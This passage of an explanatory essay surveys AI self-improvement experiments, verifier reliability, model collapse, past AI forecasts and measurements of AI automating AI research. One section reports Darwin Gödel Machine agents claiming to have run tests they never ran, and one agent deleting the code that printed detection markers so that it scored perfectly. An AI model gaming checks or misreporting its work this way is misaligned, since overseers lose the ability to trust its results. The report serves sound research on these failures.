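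Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that this run took 21 days to pass AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against top professionals.

| Training time | Rating reached | Gain per day since the previous row | Gain per doubling of training time |
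|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 3,739 (the version that beat Lee) | | |
| 21 days | 4,858 (Master) | 57 | 290 |
| 40 days | 5,185 | 17 | 350 |

The first row comes from the smaller network, so the gains are approximate. They suggest that learning continued, but each further gain of the same size took about twice as much training as the one before. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar pattern in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength grew as a power of the computation used. Since Elo measures the logarithm of strength, each doubling of computation added the same number of points. Elo gains therefore slow as training continues, even though the verifier is perfect and the program always has an opponent at its own level.

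DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two. But it played its training games on 5,000 specialised chips, so the four hours amount to more than two years on a single chip. The team also trained a separate network for each game, so nothing it learned about chess helped it with shogi.

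AlphaGo Zero could change its weights but not its design. Its developers found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Together these gains equal most of the 1,446-point difference between the version that beat Lee Sedol and the final program. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, told AFP (2017) that people had come up with the clever insights, and that he would start to worry when software began to suggest them.

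### Language models that train on their own answers

Most questions have no rules that determine a winner, but many have answers that people already know. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such questions to improve GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights:

1. **Generate.** Show the model a few worked examples and have it reason its way to an answer to each question.
2. **Check.** Compare its answers with the known ones.
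3. **Keep.** Save the reasoning that led to correct answers. If the model was wrong, tell it the answer, ask for the reasoning again and save that if it now reaches the answer.
4. **Retrain.** Train the original model on the saved reasoning, then repeat the process with the result.

One round of self-training raised the model's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums of numbers with up to five digits. Its accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, about level with a model 30 times its size. But on school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7% after dozens of rounds.

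Without the hints in step 3, the loop stops when the model can't solve any new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it gets wrong. The model also needs some initial ability for the loop to start. GPT-2, an older model, didn't have enough even for arithmetic.

People still had to supply the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this need by having one model invent programming puzzles and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. For inventing a puzzle, the model earns a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the puzzle, but it earns nothing if it always or never succeeds. A puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75.

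A version with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.2 points on coding and mathematics tests. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on human examples. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The two larger models started with almost the same average score, so the difference between their gains probably reflects size. On tests similar to the puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps while the others continued to improve, so how far the system could improve depended on the model that people had started it with.

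R-Zero, also from 2025, did without Python. One copy of a model asks questions, and another answers each several times and treats its most common answer as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the questioner's reward as

1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is highest when the answers split evenly, so the questioner learns to find questions that confuse the solver. For a model with 4 billion weights, R-Zero's developers reported an average mathematics score of 42.6 at the start and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three rounds. Nearly all the gain came in the first round. Meanwhile the questions became harder, and the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. In a review of such systems, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves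 When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that performance in R-Zero peaks early and then declines. Another problem is that new questions may only look new. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that they often have different wording but exercise the same skills.

SEAL, a third system from 2025, has a model write its own training material about a new text. The model is rewarded if training on this material improves its answers to questions about the text. Two rounds raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%. However, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced SEAL, reports that the model gradually got worse at earlier texts as it learned new ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a test for forgetting, which each change must pass before it becomes part of the model.

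### Why checking has to be more reliable than generating

Suppose that a model retrains on every answer its verifier accepts, and then gives each kind of answer as often as it appeared in the training data. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. After one round,

new p / (1 − new p) = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

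The improvement comes entirely from the verifier's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so if t equals f, p stays the same however many rounds the model completes. This is roughly what happens when a model checks its own work and is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

Checking an answer also has to take little work, because a model may need many attempts to produce one right answer. A single multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding those factors takes many trial divisions. Liu and colleagues argue that this difference is what allows a model to train itself beyond its current ability. They suggest that the difference is large in mathematics and very small in correcting grammar, and that in healthcare checking an answer may even be harder than producing one.

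A verifier with a low error rate can still be unsafe. For example, a model might be right 5% of the time, and two verifiers might both accept every right answer. Verifier A also accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. Verifier B rejects almost all wrong answers but always accepts one kind of mistake, which at first makes up 5% of the model's answers.

| | Right answers with verifier A | Right answers with verifier B |
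|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| Round 1 | 34% | 50% |
| Round 2 | 84% | 50% |
| Round 3 | 98% | 50% |

Verifier B accepts only about 5% of wrong answers at the start, half as many as A, and gives the better result after one round. But from then on the model makes the same mistake half the time, and nothing in the loop can correct it. Anyone who used verifier B to measure progress would see a score of 100%. Real verifiers also have such blind spots. Chen and colleagues describe work in which a model writes both a program and its tests, and the tests tend to share the program's faults.

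The danger is greater if the system also chooses its own tasks, because it can drift towards tasks where the verifier fails. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested, including one based on Python's actual output.

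They then let a share of the faulty programs through:

| Faulty programs admitted | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Signs of the coming collapse were clear in the training data but faint in the test scores. With only 5% of faulty programs admitted, the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy had already jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. The problem took even longer to appear in a broader set of tests, where the score was still slightly above its starting level with 40% of faulty programs admitted.

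In the runs with no filter and a reward for agreement, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned it nearly the maximum reward. The score rose without the achievement it was meant to measure, as also happened when one of Eurisko's rules credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

A strict filter prevented collapse, but in one of the filtered runs the model still stopped improving at about step 440, after learning quickly for the first 160 steps and more slowly after that. By late in training, fewer than 1% of the programs it proposed were both valid and at a useful level of difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside, and several other designs from 2026 also bring in something the model did not produce. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model makes up questions with the help of a search engine. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026),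 the model starts from theorems it has not yet proved and invents related ones, and the program Lean checks its proofs. Here too, the model's range of answers or of problems could shrink until learning stopped, so the design includes a third role that rates the quality of each invented problem.

### Model collapse

Without any verifier, models trained on the output of earlier models degrade, which is known as model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

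Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and each generation trains on a thousand sentences from the previous generation's output. The chance that all thousand sentences omit the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once a generation has missed it, later generations can't recover it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the original data away. In a simple statistical model, they compared two ways of training. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If the output is added to everything before it, including the original data, the error is at most

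1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error has therefore grown tenfold in one case and by no more than 55% in the other. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

This is a good reply to the fear that model-written text will inevitably ruin later models, since developers can limit the damage by keeping the human text they have. But even then the error never falls below its initial value, so self-improvement still requires a verifier or new information.

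### Programs that rewrite their own code

A language model becomes an agent when it runs inside a program that gives it tools, such as a file editor, and lets it act repeatedly. The model can edit that program, which is much easier than altering its own weights. The best-known experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which works as follows:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Show it a record of a task that it failed, and have it change its own code.
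3. Test the new version on a set of programming problems.
4. If it still works as a programmer, add it to the archive, so that later changes can build on any version and not only on the best.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Later versions added better ways to view and edit parts of a file, and could also produce several solutions and choose between them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists an improvement from 20.0% to 50.0% on a benchmark of real software faults.

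The team also tested a version that could not change the part of itself that wrote the changes, and this version improved less. This is direct evidence that some of the gain was recursive, which few earlier projects could offer. But the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, and people chose the benchmark and wrote the procedure for selecting agents.

A program that rewrites itself can get better or worse depending on the language model it uses, even though it never changes that model. In STOP, a 2023 experiment led by Zelikman, a short program used a language model to improve other programs and then its own code. The results got better from round to round with GPT-4, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

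Some of these agents also gamed their tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers noticed that agents sometimes reported running software tests that they had never run. They had the system try to fix this, and scored its progress using markers that revealed when an agent had made up a result. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers. The developers caught it because they could read every change in the archive. A later system, AIDE², keeps a change only if the new version passes an evaluation hidden from it.

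Newer work has mainly improved how such systems choose their changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well does not always produce good successors. This rating comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring a growth factor. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns from several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another line of descent handled the same task. The paper supports this design with a simulation and a proof in a simplified model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists one 2026 system at 78.3% on a set of 60 software problems. That system used a different language model and a different selection of problems from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its higher score is weak evidence about which method of self-improvement is better.

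Agents have been less successful at writing general advice for themselves. Chen and colleagues report a benchmark that tests "skills", written procedures an agent can consult while it works. Human-written skills raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites other programs rather than its own code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it as combining model-written code, automatic evaluation and evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

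AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it relies on. It made an important routine 23% faster, which cut the models' training time by 1%. Even if it found another 1% in each of ten successive rounds, training would still take about 90% as long as before. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of this feedback loop took months.

### What a fixed test can measure

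Each of these loops changed one part of a system while people held the rest still.

| System | What the loop changed | Verifier | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Network weights | Rules of Go | Network design, search, game |
| STaR | Model weights | Known answers | Questions, training method |
| Absolute Zero | Model weights and puzzles | Python | Types of puzzle, training method |
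| R-Zero | Model weights and questions | Majority of the model's own answers | Reward formula, training method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code and tools | Programming benchmark | Language model, benchmark, selection procedure |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs | Automatic tests for each problem | Choice of problems, search method |

The experiments show that a system can improve a great deal without human examples if its verifier is reliable. They also make it easier to find out why progress stopped than the older records do, because researchers can change one part and run the loop again. Pu and colleagues showed that faulty tasks caused the collapse, whereas Lenat could only guess why Eurisko had stalled.

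These experiments are much less informative about open-ended growth. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten near the top even if the system's ability to improve itself is still growing. A steep early rise also does not prove that the growth factor is above 1. Scores for Absolute Zero's smallest model and for R-Zero levelled off well below the maximum, which is more informative, but only about those models with those training methods.

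Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its agents and their evaluation together, so that a fixed test no longer limits how far the agents can improve. But a higher score in a later round may then mean only that the test has become easier. To check whether the agents had improved, researchers would need a separate, fixed test that the system never sees.

A more direct experiment would give an early agent and a late one the same language model, computing budget and unimproved program, and compare how much each improves the program. If the late agent's lead kept growing over many generations, the loop would be producing better improvers, not just better programmers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a version that could not change its own improver is a step in this direction, but it covered a single short run with one frozen model.

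## What collections of past AI forecasts show

The histories of Eurisko, Cyc and Webmind help explain why particular predictions failed, but they don't show how often predictions about AI fail. Several researchers have collected forecasts to measure this. Some of the forecasts give dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine about as capable as a person, and others concern narrower matters such as test scores. Neither kind addresses whether a machine would keep improving by itself, so the collections are only indirect evidence about threshold claims.

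### The survey of 1972

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered questions about its future. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, and no earlier survey of this kind is known. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists how many of them chose each date for a machine at the level of an adult human:

| Expected wait | Respondents | Share |
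|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% |

Only 27% expected such a machine within 20 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this is longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was 30 to 40 years. But the later surveys may have drawn on more optimistic people. According to Coefficient Giving, most of them questioned either groups that were mostly not AI scientists or people already enthusiastic about human-level AI.

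The machine had not arrived by the end of 2022, so the 37 people who had chosen 50 years or less had predicted it too early. Only its arrival by then could have proved the other 26 wrong.

The survey was crude, since someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. But the respondents gave dates because someone asked them, not because they had a bold claim to publish. They also outnumber the other forecasters of their time. Grace found only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the largest collection, so the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic is based on few predictions. That belief may be more accurate for the field's first few years, since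 by 1972 researchers had had 16 years to learn how hard the problem was.

### A database of 257 predictions

That collection began at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the dates. Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. A whole survey therefore has the same weight as one journalist's guess.

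The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so most of the forecasters must have been badly wrong, whichever of them was right.

The two researchers also tested two old jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to seem important but too far off to embarrass anyone soon. The data fit this one better, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This similarity shows only that people in different decades chose similar waits, and the later forecasters might still have had better reasons.

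The best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, not whether the forecaster was an expert. The analysis had confused the two. Several forecasters, including Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while Goertzel did not. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

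Armstrong then divided the forecasters by what they did:

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build a general AI, including Yudkowsky and Goertzel, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away. The two groups do seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". It is not possible to tell from these forecasts which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet come.

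### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted dates for AI because research on expert judgement suggests that people judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, whereas someone predicting the first human-level machine gets none until it arrives or the predicted date passes.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) looks at individual predictions and contrasts the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

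The Dartmouth proposal had every sign of reliability. Its four authors included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the designer of an IBM computer. They divided the problem into parts and pointed to earlier successes. Dreyfus had no training in computing and ridiculed the people who did. But he was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that the programs of the time would be unable to handle ambiguity in language, and that early successes in AI tended to lead to lofty claims and then to disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable person in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth proposal over Dreyfus.

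This contrast is slightly oversimplified. The Dartmouth proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer, which is less than people usually remember. Dreyfus went too far in thinking that digital computers might be near their limit and that researchers should turn to other kinds of machine. Digital computers now converse and translate, but they learned to do so from examples, while the Dartmouth plan was to describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

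Armstrong and colleagues also scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, who could count a statement as true if it held by 2011. The volunteers judged statements true or mostly true in 42% of their assessments, false or mostly false in 46%, and unclear in the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108, and with 127 out of 147. Most of the predictions extended steady trends in computing, and 42% is a respectable score for predictions this specific. The gap between his scores and the volunteers' is a reason to be cautious about any tally in which forecasters grade their own predictions.

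### How predictions become famous

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made many of the best-known failed forecasts. *The Optimists* recounts his 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967, and the chess forecast came true thirty years late, in 1997.

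In an even more famous sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes it without its context and dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser checked the original and found that the passage is about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unusual problems and dealing with other people. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

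The context is only a partial defense of Simon's forecast. It corrects the common impression that he expected people to have nothing left to do by 1980. But he was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines' lead is smallest. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon could therefore expect people to go on working and still believe that machines would be able to do everything.

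A list of famous failed forecasts cannot show how often forecasts fail, because it leaves out accurate forecasts and those that attracted little attention. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky in 1961 that their arguments had not converted him, and asked of one of Minsky's bets, "Will I live so long?" In 1963 Shannon wrote that he expected few spectacular results from neural networks in the next decade or two. Both men were more accurate than Simon, but people seldom quote them.

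Even a thorough search for past forecasts over-represents those with early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. A person who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred, and optimists about a field are more likely to join it. The people who compile forecasts can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the database recorded this as a prediction but left out the opposing bet.

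Comparing public statements with surveys gives a rough estimate of the bias. One AI Impacts page puts it at less than a decade, while another puts the survey dates up to two decades later than those in public statements. Most of the failed forecasts would still be wrong after correcting for the bias, though the field as a whole would look less reckless.

The database also draws on a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from it into groups:

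- Five came from the earliest AI scientists.
- Eighteen came from futurists who met through a few mailing lists in the 1990s, Yudkowsky among them.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

Together these make up about 70% of the total. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but 19 is the number that fits.) Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The database therefore has almost nothing on what people expected while Lenat was building AM, Eurisko and the early Cyc.

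### Forecasts that were too slow

By contrast, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He had made some of the predictions himself, on a forecasting panel that also included superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events.

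| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
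| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two measures, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

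Todd attributes his own early misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. Several misses with a common cause are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of unrelated misses.

Some forecasters also started from outdated figures. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that gave respondents 35% as the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, although a US government institute had already measured 45%.

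Other scored forecasts from these years are more mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five that had come due by September 2026, only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. One of the misses was Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two tallies can both be right, because loud predictions tend to be extreme, while Todd's panel gave numbers on questions that someone else had chosen.

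*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, also predicted faster progress than occurred at first. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes its creators' finding that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports that the leading companies were closer together than the creators had expected. Revenue grew faster than predicted. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion at that point.

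A tournament held in 2022 covers a longer period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 participants on 38 questions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. However, Longterm Wiki (2026) reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that did happen, and experts 24.6%. These figures leave out the advances that did not happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur, and the forecaster will seem inaccurate if judged only on those ten. Judging Simon's generation by its famous failures is the reverse mistake, because it leaves out the predictions that came true.

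The bias may not be permanent either. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 check of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak evidence that people had expected AI to progress faster than it did. Rethink Priorities scored machine-learning researchers' 2016 forecasts and found a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster would score 0. The researchers did only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

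Some forecasts got the timing right. People who extrapolated the trend in AI's forecasting ability had expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and Alexander concluded in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that it had.

### Why some forecasts are early and others late

Old threshold claims gave dates that were too early, and many recent capability forecasts gave dates that were too late. These errors are compatible because the forecasts were about different things. A benchmark score counts no matter how many engineers and chips the developers needed to reach it, whereas no amount of typing in knowledge could have brought about Lenat's crossover. The speed of recent progress is therefore good evidence that AI abilities can grow faster than most people expect, but weak evidence about whether their growth factor is above 1 without human help.

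The forecasters also had different reasons for forecasting. Lenat, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were describing their own projects, for which they needed money or recruits. Panel members answer because someone asks them, and a cautious member will assume that unusually fast progress is about to slow down.

Panels can also start from a measured trend a year or two long. Nobody had such a trend for self-improvement in 1965 or 1989, and a forecast of something that has never happened depends much more on the forecaster's theory. Todd's results are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because people in AI have a reputation for hype, but they don't make a threshold claim more likely to be right if its mechanism is wrong.

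### Ten failures and no success

People sometimes turn the record of failure into a probability. Suppose that ten deadlines for a self-improving machine have passed without one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, a given value of p has a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under these weights is

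∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Ten failures give 1/12, or about 8%, as the chance that the next deadline will succeed.

The ten deadlines came from only four people. Good set four of them as his dates moved, Lenat set three, Yudkowsky two, and Goertzel one, which depended on funding that never came. Repeating a mistaken argument with a new date does not test anything new. Counting each person once, rather than each deadline, gives an estimate of 1/6, or 17%, which is double the earlier estimate even though there is no new evidence about machines.

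The trials also had different chances of success, because the forecasters relied on different mechanisms. The failure of hand-typed knowledge in 1994 is weak evidence about a neural network that learns from text, though some obstacles recur, such as the lack of a reliable verifier. Laplace's rule gives an old failure full weight whether or not its cause still applies.

The deadlines also differ in length. Lenat's 1989 forecast for Cyc covered five years, while Good's 1965 forecast covered 35. The rule assigns a probability of 1/12 to the next deadline whether it falls next month or at the end of the century.

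Counting years instead of deadlines solves this problem. Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop, so the rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, in the next ten. But in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given an even chance of success within the first year, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

Tom Davidson corrected this in 2021 in a report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. His subject was AI able to do essentially all human mental work, not a machine that keeps improving itself. He replaced Laplace's formula with

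1 / (1/f + n)

where f is the chance of success in the first trial. Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2. Davidson chose f by looking at how often other ambitious research goals succeed, and one of his central values was 1/300 per year. After 70 years of failure this gives 1/370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten, roughly a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

He also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, instead of as a year. When spending grows quickly, a single year contains many trials, which raises the estimate for the near future. Combining these approaches, he estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036. This is close to 1/12 only by coincidence, because his method didn't count anyone's past deadlines.

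A method of this kind can't give much weight to an unbroken record of failure, because every event has such a record before it first happens. Someone who counted forecasts of a computer chess champion in 1996 would have found no successes, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov a year later. The progress of chess programs would have been a better guide. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence and meant his 8% as a starting point for forecasters to adjust based on what AI systems can do.

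## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Forecasters can now adjust a starting point like Davidson's using evidence from inside AI companies, where models help build their successors. The companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do themselves (AI R&D automation) and how much this speeds up progress. The closest equivalent in the older cases is Lenat's guess that Eurisko deserved 40% of the credit for winning at Traveller.

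### Counting code and tasks

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic found that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the filing. If both figures count code in the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, and no estimate of Anthropic's research progress rose nearly as fast. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

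Figures from other companies are older and cover engineering in general. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in mid-2025 that AI wrote over 30% of the company's new code, but estimated that its engineers were only about 10% faster. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its engineers were merging 70% more code changes a week and nearly all used its coding agent, Codex.

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a weakness because Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias might also exaggerate how much it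 leads. But a constant bias could not explain the rise, so the increase is more believable than the 26% estimate itself.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them instant. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the job goes five times faster at most. In general, if AI takes over a share p of the original hours and does that part s times as fast, the speed-up is

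1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. If AI does a share p of the job, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however fast the AI becomes.

| Share of the original hours that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
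| 99% | 100 |

The last few percent matter most. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit as much as going from nothing to 90%.

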